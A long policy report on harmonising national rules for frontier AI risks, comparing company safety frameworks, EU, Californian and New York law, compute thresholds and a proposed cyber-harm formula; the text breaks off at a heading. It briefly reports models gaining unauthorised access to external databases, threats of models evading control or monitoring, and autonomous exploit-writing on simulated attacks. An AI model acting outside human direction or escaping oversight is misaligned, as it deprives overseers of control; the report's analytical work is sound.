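# Coordinating national standards for frontier AI risks: biological misuse, cyber attack and loss of control

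## What regulators would be coordinating

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Laws usually identify them by the amount of computation used to train them. Several governments now regulate or test these models. Some list more dangers than others, but three recur: help with biological weapons, help with cyber attacks, and loss of control, meaning that a system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily correct or stop it. A company that offers one model in many countries faces several regulators with much the same concerns, but each can set its own thresholds, tests and required safeguards. Coordination would make these compatible, so that the same evidence could satisfy more than one regulator.

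Biological and cyber risks are misuse risks, in which a person does harm with a model's help. In early 2025 OpenAI tested its research assistant, deep research, before adding safeguards, and judged such models close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, cites this finding in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Mythos has since found thousands of unknown flaws across virtually every major operating system and browser and written working attacks on them without human guidance, with the cheapest runs costing under $50.

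Loss of control can happen without an attacker. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, lists models' unauthorised access to external databases among the risks that were once hypothetical and are now documented. Such access fits the first half of the definition, acting outside human direction. The second half, whether people could still stop the system, is harder to test.

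### The chain every regime shares

Companies and regulators follow roughly the same steps for each of these dangers. They identify the danger, measure whether a model has the abilities needed to cause it, compare the result with a threshold, require safeguards if the model has crossed it, and then check and report.

OpenAI's published rules on biology show how the steps connect. The danger is that a novice could create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI measures uplift, which is how much better people do with the model than without it. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives meaningful help, compared with the tools available in 2021, to anyone with a basic relevant technical background. OpenAI does not deploy such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A document that sets out these steps is called a safety framework, and the laws largely build on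 such frameworks. California requires large developers to publish one and comply with it. Under the EU Code of Practice, which developers may follow to show that they meet the EU AI Act, they set measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine texts on frontier models: six US state bills, the EU Code, one set of voluntary commitments and a proposal by Anthropic. Under all nine, developers are expected to write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess risks and mitigate them. California's governor vetoed one of the nine and others are still drafts, so the comparison is better evidence of shared thinking than of common legal requirements. The texts also differ in which models and harms they cover.

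### From Bletchley to binding law

The shared chain began as company policy. METR proposed safety frameworks in 2023, and the first one appeared that September. In November the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the EU and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration that singled out cybersecurity, biotechnology and problems of control. The declaration set no thresholds and was not binding.

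At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed a more specific agreement, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a framework with thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. The companies chose the thresholds themselves, and nobody could penalise a signatory that published nothing. Six of the twenty, including Mistral and Zhipu, still had no framework when METR updated its list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, in late 2025.

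Summit diplomacy then drifted away from safety. The 2025 meeting in Paris became the AI Action Summit and the 2026 meeting in India the AI Impact Summit, a change that CSIS reads as a turn towards investment and adoption. Legislators, by contrast, moved towards regulating safety. The EU had enacted its AI Act in 2024. California's frontier law, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026 (National Law Review, *California's SB 53*, 2026), and by October New York and Illinois had enacted their own laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The US federal government has no such law, but in October 2026 its Super Intelligence Force commissioned a report on risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and model control, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

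### How alike the company frameworks are

Since the laws rely on the companies' own documents, regulators inherit whatever agreement or disagreement those documents contain. In December 2025, METR counted the common elements of twelve published frameworks. Nine contain capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger extra safeguards. Nine state conditions for halting deployment, and eight state conditions for halting development. All twelve describe some form of accountability, such as internal or outside oversight. Only seven commit the company to drawing out a model's full abilities during testing. This matters for coordination because a weak test can make a dangerous model appear to fall below any threshold.

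METR also recorded which dangers each company covers, and found that most frameworks include biological and cyber threats. The third danger is usually AI that automates AI research. A minority of frameworks include loss of control, under that or a similar name, so regulators have less company practice to build on there than for biological and cyber threats.

METR appears to have published no later count, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) still relied on this one in July 2026. The count is partly out of date, since it used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and METR's index of *Published company policies* now lists five later versions. In the summer of 2026, the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that grades AI companies on safety, looked at a different sample of nine companies. Three of them (DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai) had no published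 framework, and the institute urged Mistral to publish a full one. METR's twelve companies include no Chinese ones, so agreement among them does not show that the whole industry agrees.

The presence of an element in a framework also doesn't show how much the company has promised. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from aviation, nuclear power and other hazardous industries. The median score was 18%, and scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. METR counts accountability as present in all twelve frameworks, but seven of them scored zero for involving internal auditors. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and the measures against loss of control were mostly plans for research. The criteria are strict for such a young field, but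 a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could close much of the gap without new science.

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford-led study, explains where the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta fall short as a basis for common rules. It compares them with international risk management standards, chiefly ISO 31000 and its AI counterpart. The standards describe four steps: identify risks, analyse them, evaluate them against criteria, and treat them. These steps are close to the chain above, but the terms differ. In the standards, "risk evaluation" means comparing a result with the criteria, whereas AI companies use "model evaluation" for the test that produces the result.

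The larger gap is in thresholds. In the standards, a risk criterion is based on how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Aviation, for example, limits catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours. Company thresholds mostly describe what a model can do and seldom state how that relates to likelihood or severity, so an outsider cannot tell whether two companies' top tiers represent the same level of risk. The companies may make this link internally, since Ziosi and colleagues could judge only published text. Aviation also has decades of flight records to draw on, while nobody has a comparable record for AI-assisted biological attacks.

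The standards also have weaknesses. Their drafters had single-purpose systems in mind, and ISO reviews its standards only every five years. The frameworks include useful measures that the general standards mostly lack, such as early-warning signs that trigger deeper testing, and testing by outsiders. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that a good standard for frontier AI would combine the rigour of the existing standards with the specifics of the frameworks. That seems right, but it leaves open who would write such a standard.

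### Degrees of coordination

Governments can coordinate loosely or tightly. In an invented example, two regulators want to know whether a model helps untrained people do a laboratory task that is a harmless stand-in for making a pathogen. In a trial, 30 of 100 people succeed with the model and 20 of 100 without it.

With a shared vocabulary, regulators mean the same thing by "untrained" and by "uplift". Companies do not share these definitions. In the texts that METR collected, Anthropic's threshold concerns people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree, while that of G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, concerns someone with only introductory biology. OpenAI measures uplift against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind measures it against a world without generative AI. A trial that settles whether a model meets one company's threshold may therefore not settle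 whether it meets another's.

With shared measurement, two regulators accept the same trial and record the same uplift, 10 percentage points, but they may still disagree about whether that is alarming. A common floor partly resolves this disagreement by obliging both to require safeguards at 10 points at the latest, while letting either require them at 5. Identical rules would make both act at exactly 10 and demand the same safeguards. A floor is of little use without shared measurement, since a regulator could comply on paper by choosing a test that hardly any model fails. Anterola and colleagues therefore define harmonisation as a common minimum plus a shared way of measuring, with everyone free to be stricter.

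In general use, harmonisation has a wider meaning, which is making the rules or measurements of different jurisdictions the same or compatible. For example, the EU sets safety requirements for toys across its whole market, European standards bodies supply the technical detail, and a toy that meets the standards can be sold in any member state. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) describes how the EU is trying the same method with its AI Act.

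Under equivalence, the rules stay different, but one regulator decides that complying with another's rule satisfies its own. The EU and the United States did this for organic food in 2012, with some exceptions over antibiotics. Under mutual recognition, regulators accept one another's tests or certificates, although their rules may differ. For example, American and European medicines regulators accept each other's inspections of drug factories, but each still decides which drugs to approve.

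### Why coordinate, and why not

The most obvious problem with regulators acting separately is duplicated work. If four regulators each wanted their own assessment of three risks before a release, a company would face twelve assessments when three might be enough. Current laws rarely require separate assessments. Most let the company choose its own tests, and one well-written framework can satisfy several laws. The difficulties so far come from differences in details such as deadlines. New York requires incident reports within 72 hours, while the deadlines in California and the EU Code depend on the incident's severity. Coordination will save more work if more regulators start to require their own tests.

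A stronger reason to coordinate is that careful companies are under pressure to match lax ones. Safeguards cost money and delay releases, and they protect the public less if a rival offers the same dangerous ability without them. Anthropic calls safety "a collective action problem", and Google DeepMind writes that its framework protects society only if all relevant organisations offer similar protection, as Anterola and colleagues point out. There are signs that the pressure has an effect. By the Future of Life Institute's account, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if they approach a red line, some of them citing competitors. Stelling and colleagues add that several companies measure a model's risk relative to what rivals already offer, so one company's lapse can lower the standard for the rest. This doesn't prove that competition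 caused the companies to weaken or drop their pledges, and a shared minimum standard would relieve the pressure only if somebody enforced it.

Testing expertise is also scarce. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examine leading models, and CSIS reports that CAISI has agreements with five developers for access before release. During 2026, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Few other governments have anything similar, though an international network, NAAIMES, works on common methods. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 2026. It found that most had fairly well-prepared institutions but were weaker at technical evaluation and verifying compliance, though it could have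 missed work that security agencies keep secret. A regulator without a laboratory has to trust the company or use another regulator's results, and it needs enough expertise to interpret those results.

There are also serious objections to common standards. If regulators write them early, they may lock in bad rules, and a standard shared by many governments is slower to change than one country's law. A government that accepts a shared threshold gives up some of its freedom to decide what risks its people will bear. Evidence detailed enough to convince a foreign regulator may also expose trade secrets or, if it describes a dangerous test, help an attacker.

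## Comparing the frontier AI laws already in force

A regulator that wants to use evidence gathered for another government needs to know where the two laws overlap. The most important texts are the EU AI Act with its Code of Practice, California's SB 53, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The EU and Californian laws are in force, while New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Illinois law also relies on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute.

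### Building the table

A useful comparison table has one question per row, with each answer taken from the legal text, because summaries often blur the difference between a duty to do something and a duty to describe it. In the text published by the New York State Senate, for example, a large developer's framework must describe how the developer handles "using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks". This only requires the developer to set out its approach, so the entry "outside assessment required" would be wrong, and a developer that openly used no third parties would probably comply.

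The EU column needs a further check because only the AI Act is binding. A company that does not sign the Code can comply with the Act in another way.

| Question | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does it apply? | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| Which models? | Presumed above 10^25 operations; the Commission can add or exempt models | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations |
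| Which companies? | Any size | Any size, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | As in California |
| Which risks? | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attack; loss of control; harmful manipulation (all from the Code) | The same weapons; cyber attack or serious crime by an unsupervised model; a model evading control | As in California |
| What counts as a catastrophe? | No number | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | As in California |
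| What must be public? | A summary of training data; summaries of the framework and model report where needed (Code) | The framework, and a report on each new model | As in California |
| Is outside assessment required? | Usually (Code) | No, but the company must disclose its use | As in California |
| What is the highest fine? | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

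The two state columns are nearly identical. The notable differences are between the states and the EU, and several need more explanation than a table cell allows.

### What the laws mean by catastrophe

Under both state laws, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyber attack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

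These conditions cover the three dangers unevenly. They cover biological misuse well, except where the model's information was already publicly available in much the same form. The cyber clause is narrower, because it seems to exclude attacks that a human supervises throughout. If a criminal used a model to break into a payment network and caused $2 billion in damage, the clause would probably apply if the criminal had typed one instruction and left the model to do the rest, but seemingly not if the criminal had directed every step. The EU Code has no such condition, and its cyber category includes models that make human attackers more capable.

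The harm must also come from a "single incident". Thirty separate attacks on hospitals that cost $50 million each would total $1.5 billion, but none would come near the limit alone. A regulator could argue that thirty attacks with one model in one week are a single incident, and the definition doesn't settle whether they are.

The EU AI Act defines "systemic risk" as a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market through the models' reach or through harm to things like public health, safety and fundamental rights, and can spread at scale. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage. This makes it broader than one with such thresholds, but also makes it harder for a company to know in advance whether a given danger qualifies.

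The states' figures specify how severe a harm must be, but not how likely. A "foreseeable and material" risk could mean a chance of one in ten or one in ten thousand, so two regulators using the same 50-death definition could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

The same figures nevertheless appear in a draft federal bill by Anthropic, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The bill would use 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion as the condition for blocking a model. Figures that were first used to trigger paperwork would then determine whether a company may release its product, so the missing half of the definition would matter much more.

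### Who sees the evidence, and who checks it

Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) lists four main duties under SB 53. Developers must publish a framework, publish a report before offering a new model to others, send risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents. The risk assessments are summaries that concern the company's internal use of its models. California therefore learns most of what it knows about a released model from the published documents, after the company has removed trade secrets and anything that might endanger security.

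The EU arrangement is almost the reverse, since under the Code a company gives the European Commission's AI Office its full framework and a detailed report on each model, but publishes summaries only as far as they are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. European officials may therefore know much that Californian officials do not, while California's law may give researchers more to read than the EU law would by itself. The documents filed with the AI Office are more valuable for coordination, because a foreign regulator could use them to check a company's reasoning, but they are also the ones the company least wants to circulate.

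The Code also requires companies to bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is demonstrably as safe as one already assessed or the company has searched and found nobody qualified. The two states require a company to disclose how far outside evaluators took part, but allow it to report that none did. In a Carnegie report, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe California's approach as one of trust and verification, in which companies design the safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check their claims. So far the law provides more fully for disclosure than for ways to check what companies disclose.

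Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through appointed experts, and require a company to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the EU market. It can impose the fines in the table for breaches of the Act. Breaking a commitment in the Code is not itself an offence, but the Commission takes those commitments into account when it sets a fine. Models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

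Maximum fines are much higher in the EU than in California or New York. A company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million in the EU. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, according to BillTrack50, and New York caps the fine for a first violation at the same amount. In both states, these fines apply only to large developers. A $1 million fine would hardly affect a leading AI company's budget, so the state laws work mainly through publicity and the embarrassment of being sued by the attorney general for breaking a public promise.

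### China, South Korea and Japan

South Korea's rules are the closest to the American ones. Its AI Basic Act, which took effect on January 22, 2026, requires developers of very large models to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and to have a system for responding to incidents. The implementing decree uses 10^26 operations as one of the conditions. The Act does not name biological, cyber or control risks. Its maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised companies at least a year's grace before collecting any fines.

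Under measures from 2023, China requires a company whose public chatbot could influence opinion to register its algorithm and pass a security assessment, which deals largely with what the chatbot may say. China's binding rules mostly do not address the three dangers covered in this report. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which a national standards committee and partner bodies issued in September 2025, discusses loss of control, cyber attacks and the misuse of knowledge about biological and other weapons, but it is guidance and carries no fines.

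Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 is lighter still. Companies are expected to cooperate with government policy, and ministries can investigate problems and give advice, but the Act has no penalties or compute threshold. A company's evidence prepared for the EU would therefore more than cover what South Korea and Japan require on these risks. Western evidence would cover little of what China's binding rules require.

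### One company, two models

Suppose a company with several billion dollars in revenue offers two models in the EU, California and New York. It trained the smaller one with 6×10^25 operations and the larger one with 2×10^26.

Both models exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute, so the law presumes that they carry systemic risk. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. For each model, it must keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. It must also test the model, including by trying to provoke bad behaviour, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. The company may argue that the smaller model is an exception and poses no systemic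 risk, but the duties continue while the Commission considers the argument.

California's requirements apply only to the larger model. The company must publish a framework that covers it and, at release, a report summarizing its risk assessments and their results. The company must also send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, by default every three months, and report critical incidents. From January 2027, New York requires the same, with its own reporting deadline. It also requires the company to file a disclosure statement about its ownership and contacts, renew it every two years, and pay a share of the regulator's costs. Neither state requires any of this for the smaller model, although the company must give the EU a full account of it.

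For the larger model, one set of tests could meet many of the requirements. New York's law lets a company include the required information in a longer document, such as the technical report that companies often publish with a new model. A report written to the EU Code's standard, with secrets removed, could therefore supply most of the information both states require.

Both states count the operations used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) or other material modification. If the company uses another 5×10^25 operations to improve the smaller model, the total reaches 1.1×10^26 and the model becomes a frontier model under state law. Its status in the EU stays the same because it had already passed the EU threshold.

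The EU's count is broader because a recital that guides interpretation of the AI Act includes the computation a company uses to generate synthetic training data. If a company trains a model with 6×10^24 operations on text that took another 5×10^24 to generate, the total is 1.1×10^25, which exceeds the EU threshold. The state laws don't mention synthetic data, so a company could reasonably leave that computation out.

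The outcome also changes when another company does the fine-tuning. Under guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, a company that modifies another's model takes on the developer's duties if it uses more than a third of the original computation. For the smaller model, a third is 2×10^25, so an outside company that added 3×10^25 would become responsible for it in the EU. In the states, the total would be 9×10^25, still under the 10^26 limit. If the same company added 3×10^25 to the larger model, it would stay below a third and owe no developer's duties in the EU. The modified model would be over 10^26, but the state laws define a "frontier developer" as someone who has used that much computation themselves, so the outside company would probably owe no developer's duties there either.

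### The Kaplan statement

The smaller model in this example is more typical than it appeared before December 4, 2026, when Anthropic's chief science officer published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used under 10^26 operations, including some that set new performance records, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports. Kaplan's explanation is that training methods have improved so quickly that computation is no longer a good guide to what a model can do.

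Anthropic later clarified that the figure also includes the reinforcement learning that follows the main training run, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. California and New York count reinforcement learning too, so the figure can be compared with the threshold at which they regulate a model. Most of the year's Claude models therefore fall below that threshold.

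The laws still cover Anthropic itself. A reply to backslashN points out that "most" is consistent with the biggest Claude models having used more than 10^26 operations, and one such model is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer that must publish a framework. But the framework and the state reports have to cover only its frontier models. If Anthropic released a model that led the field in hacking but stayed under 10^26, it would owe neither state a report on it. The company may well publish one anyway, but the public would be relying on its goodwill.

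A second difficulty is that outsiders cannot easily tell where a model falls. New York requires a report to state the release date, supported languages and intended uses, but not the computation used in training. If a company publishes no report on a model, the public cannot tell whether the model is exempt or the company is in breach. Outside estimates are a poor substitute for disclosure. In the LessWrong discussion, a commenter who had put one family of Claude models at about 3×10^26 lowered the guess after Kaplan's statement. The EU is better placed because the technical documentation it requires must include the computation.

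The EU's threshold of 10^25 works better for now, although "under 10^26" doesn't show how many Claude models are also under 10^25. If some are, the EU has two remedies that the states lack. The Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its abilities or its number of users, and it can change the threshold without a new law. In California the legislature would have to act, although SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027. The legislature also found, in the text reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that models "behind the frontier" may come to pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

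The states could adopt 10^25, though that proposal already has opponents. In October 2026 the technology investor David Sacks attacked a draft bill by Anthropic that would use that figure, arguing that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports. He is right that it would cover more companies over time, since more can afford 10^25 operations each year. Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) argues that a broad definition burdens fairly harmless models and a narrow one misses dangerous ones. Better training methods make both problems worse. If they improve threefold, a model that needed 3×10^26 operations can be rebuilt with 10^26, which equals the states' limit but does not exceed it, while harmless hobby projects may be using more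 operations.

Kaplan's data suggest that pretraining loss would fail as a replacement for computation in deciding which models a law covers. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies use it to pace their progress. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. Small gaps mean little, because the companies measure loss on different data and the test conditions for the index varied. The o3 result is harder to dismiss, because the more capable model had the worse loss.

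Kaplan would instead combine tests of finished models' abilities, tests of whether they can escape monitoring, and a measure of how much AI contributes to developing new AI. But somebody would have to run these tests before knowing whether the law applies. Computation is worth keeping as an easy first filter, since a company knows the figure before training ends. A sensible common rule would use it to identify companies rather than individual models. Once a developer had trained a model above the threshold, its duties would extend to every model it released that matched or exceeded that one on agreed tests, however little computation the newer models took. This would be a modest change to the text of the states' laws, since their revenue test already applies to the company. The rule would still miss a small newcomer that built a dangerous model with little computation, so regulators would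 also need something like the Commission's power to designate.

### How New York came to use California's words

The two state laws started out different. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 set the threshold for harm at 100 deaths or serious injuries, instead of 50. It barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm, and allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), it applied to models that both took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train.

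California enacted SB 53 that September, and in his signing statement Governor Newsom called it a blueprint for other states. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York bill in December, she complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and announced that the legislature had agreed to amend it. A bill with the changes followed in January 2026 and largely matched California's law, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025, later updated). Hochul signed the amendments on March 27, according to the firm's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

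California had a finished text that companies were already preparing to comply with, and New York's governor, who wanted more precise language, could copy it. This harmonised the two laws with little effort and without a treaty or joint committee. It took about six months from California's signature to New York's final one.

In copying California's law, New York gave up the stricter parts of its own bill. It dropped the release ban and cut the maximum fines by 90%. According to MultiState, the final law also lacks the outside audits and whistleblower protection found in earlier drafts. California does protect whistleblowers, so New York's law is weaker than California's on this point. New York also dropped a clause in the June 2025 bill that covered models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a frontier one, if that training cost more than $5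 million. That clause now looks important because it would have covered some capable models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, whose regulation is uncertain after Kaplan's statement.

New York kept a shorter deadline for incident reports and created an office in its Department of Financial Services with authority to write further rules. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) single out this office in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Its rules could make the two laws diverge again, and so could changes in California. In a press release of November 18, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight. If California turns them into law, New York does not have to follow. Neither state's attorney general has to adopt the other's interpretation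 of the shared wording, either. Copying made the texts match in March 2026, but keeping them matched would take some continuing arrangement.

### The federal bills

For most of 2026, proposals in Congress aimed to end such differences by overriding state laws. A bipartisan draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have suspended those laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July the two backed the FRONTIER Act, which would set national rules on transparency, audits and incident reports to avoid having rules that vary by state (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By mid-September eleven AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

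By December 4 the position had changed. There were three serious bills, none of them law, and none would override stronger state laws, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how much they require:

- **FRONTIER**, which Trahan has revised and which Obernolte no longer formally backs, is the least prescriptive. It sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent organisations to verify companies' work.
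- **MONITOR**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company released an advanced model. Independent organisations would again do the checking.
- **SAFE AI** is a discussion draft with one Republican supporter. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use as well as before release. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models took against third parties. CAISI, the federal testing centre renamed CAISSI during 2026, could require companies to set limits on how fast capabilities grow and to keep to them.

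Either MONITOR or SAFE AI would make US rules stricter than the EU's, under which a company notifies the regulator but does not need its permission to release a model. Under SAFE AI, the Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model, but most other measures would start 18 months after the bill was signed. Even if it were signed in January 2027, it would not be fully in effect until mid-2028. Without preemption of state laws, companies would meanwhile have to comply with both federal and state rules.

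The White House's Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026, without waiting for Congress to act. New York's law, which takes effect the next day, does not require external auditors.

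## Setting a common threshold for cyber attack

A government with the legal power to block dangerous models needs a way to identify them. Cyber attack is the easiest of the three dangers to start with, because most of its damage is financial and researchers can let a model attack a simulated company network without hurting anyone. In July 2026 Anterola and colleagues used cyber attack to work out how regulators could turn the companies' different thresholds into one common minimum. Regulators could apply the same steps to biological misuse, where they have far less data.

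### Abilities and harms

OpenAI defines its thresholds by what a model can do. A model reaches "High" if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a broad goal.

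Google DeepMind's threshold is based on harm, and a model crosses it by giving enough uplift with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Anthropic had no cyber threshold when Anterola and colleagues compared the three policies. An earlier version of its policy had put off deciding on one. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the cyber category, although the company kept testing for it.

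The difference mattered in April 2026, when OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High for cyber capability, added safeguards and set up a vetted access programme. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on the same simulated attack, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold that required the company to respond.

OpenAI's definition of Critical has stayed much the same since then, but a model has now met it. In August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical for its next model, GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on September 1. OpenAI had rated earlier models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, only High. The other two companies had no equivalent of Critical in the policies that Anterola and colleagues compared, so regulators who wanted a common floor at that level would have only OpenAI's text to start from.

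A regulator can test a model's abilities before release, but an ability threshold doesn't account for who will have access to the model. A harm threshold can, so a regulator can use it to compare a weak model open to everyone with a strong one that only fifty banks may use. However, nobody can observe expected harm in advance. Anterola and colleagues therefore estimate harm to help decide where to set the threshold, and test an ability to see whether a model has crossed it.

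### The formula

The harm estimate starts by sorting attacks into types, such as phishing or ransomware. For each type, expected harm in a year is

**number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success**

A regulator works out the harm from each type of attack with and without AI. The difference is the harm that AI adds. Summing this added harm over all types of attack gives the total for a model that anyone can use.

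Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts of one type a year, succeed in 10% of them and do $1 million of damage with each success. The annual harm is $100 million. If an AI model raises the attempts to 1,200 and the success rate to 15%, the harm rises to $180 million, an increase of $80 million due to AI.

The last step multiplies the total by a factor for the release condition. The factor is 1 for public access. It is much smaller for vetted access, because most criminals cannot obtain the model, and 2 for downloadable weights, because users can copy the model, remove its safeguards and build it into automated tools.

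An attacker has to get through every stage of an attack, so the chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. In one chain that Anterola and colleagues set out, seven stages with chances between 50% and 90% give an overall chance of about 8%. Having alternative ways to complete a stage raises the chance of success. If phishing would get an attacker into a network 30% of the time and a software flaw 20% of the time, an attacker who tries both gets in 44% of the time, provided the two chances are independent.

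### Choosing a test

The formula needs a test result as a proxy for a model's ability to carry out real attacks. Anterola and colleagues apply three criteria to the test: current models must not already score near the maximum, outsiders must have replicated the results, and the test must be directly relevant to the risk.

Several well-known tests are unsuitable for setting a common threshold. The best models solved about 93% of Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, so it could no longer distinguish between them. OpenAI had run another benchmark, CyberGym, on an internal setup that no outsider had replicated. The full public version, with 1,507 tasks based on real software flaws, was a better candidate because the top score was only about 20%. But it tests only whether a model can exploit a flaw, which is one part of an attack.

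The indicator they chose is The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated attack on a company network. It has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. A model may use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text it reads and writes. The share of runs in which the model completes all 32 steps estimates the chance of success in the formula. Even this test did not fully meet the second criterion, because it still lacked independent replication.

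The threshold must specify the token limit used in testing. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A company could therefore keep a model below the threshold by testing it with a low limit, and an attacker could later run it with a higher one.

No model completed the attack before 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, averaged 16 steps but never finished in ten runs. In April, GPT-5.5 finished 2 of 10, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview then finished 6 of 10. It also put GPT-5.5 at 3 of 10 instead of 2, a small change that matters for the threshold.

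### Whether the test still separates models

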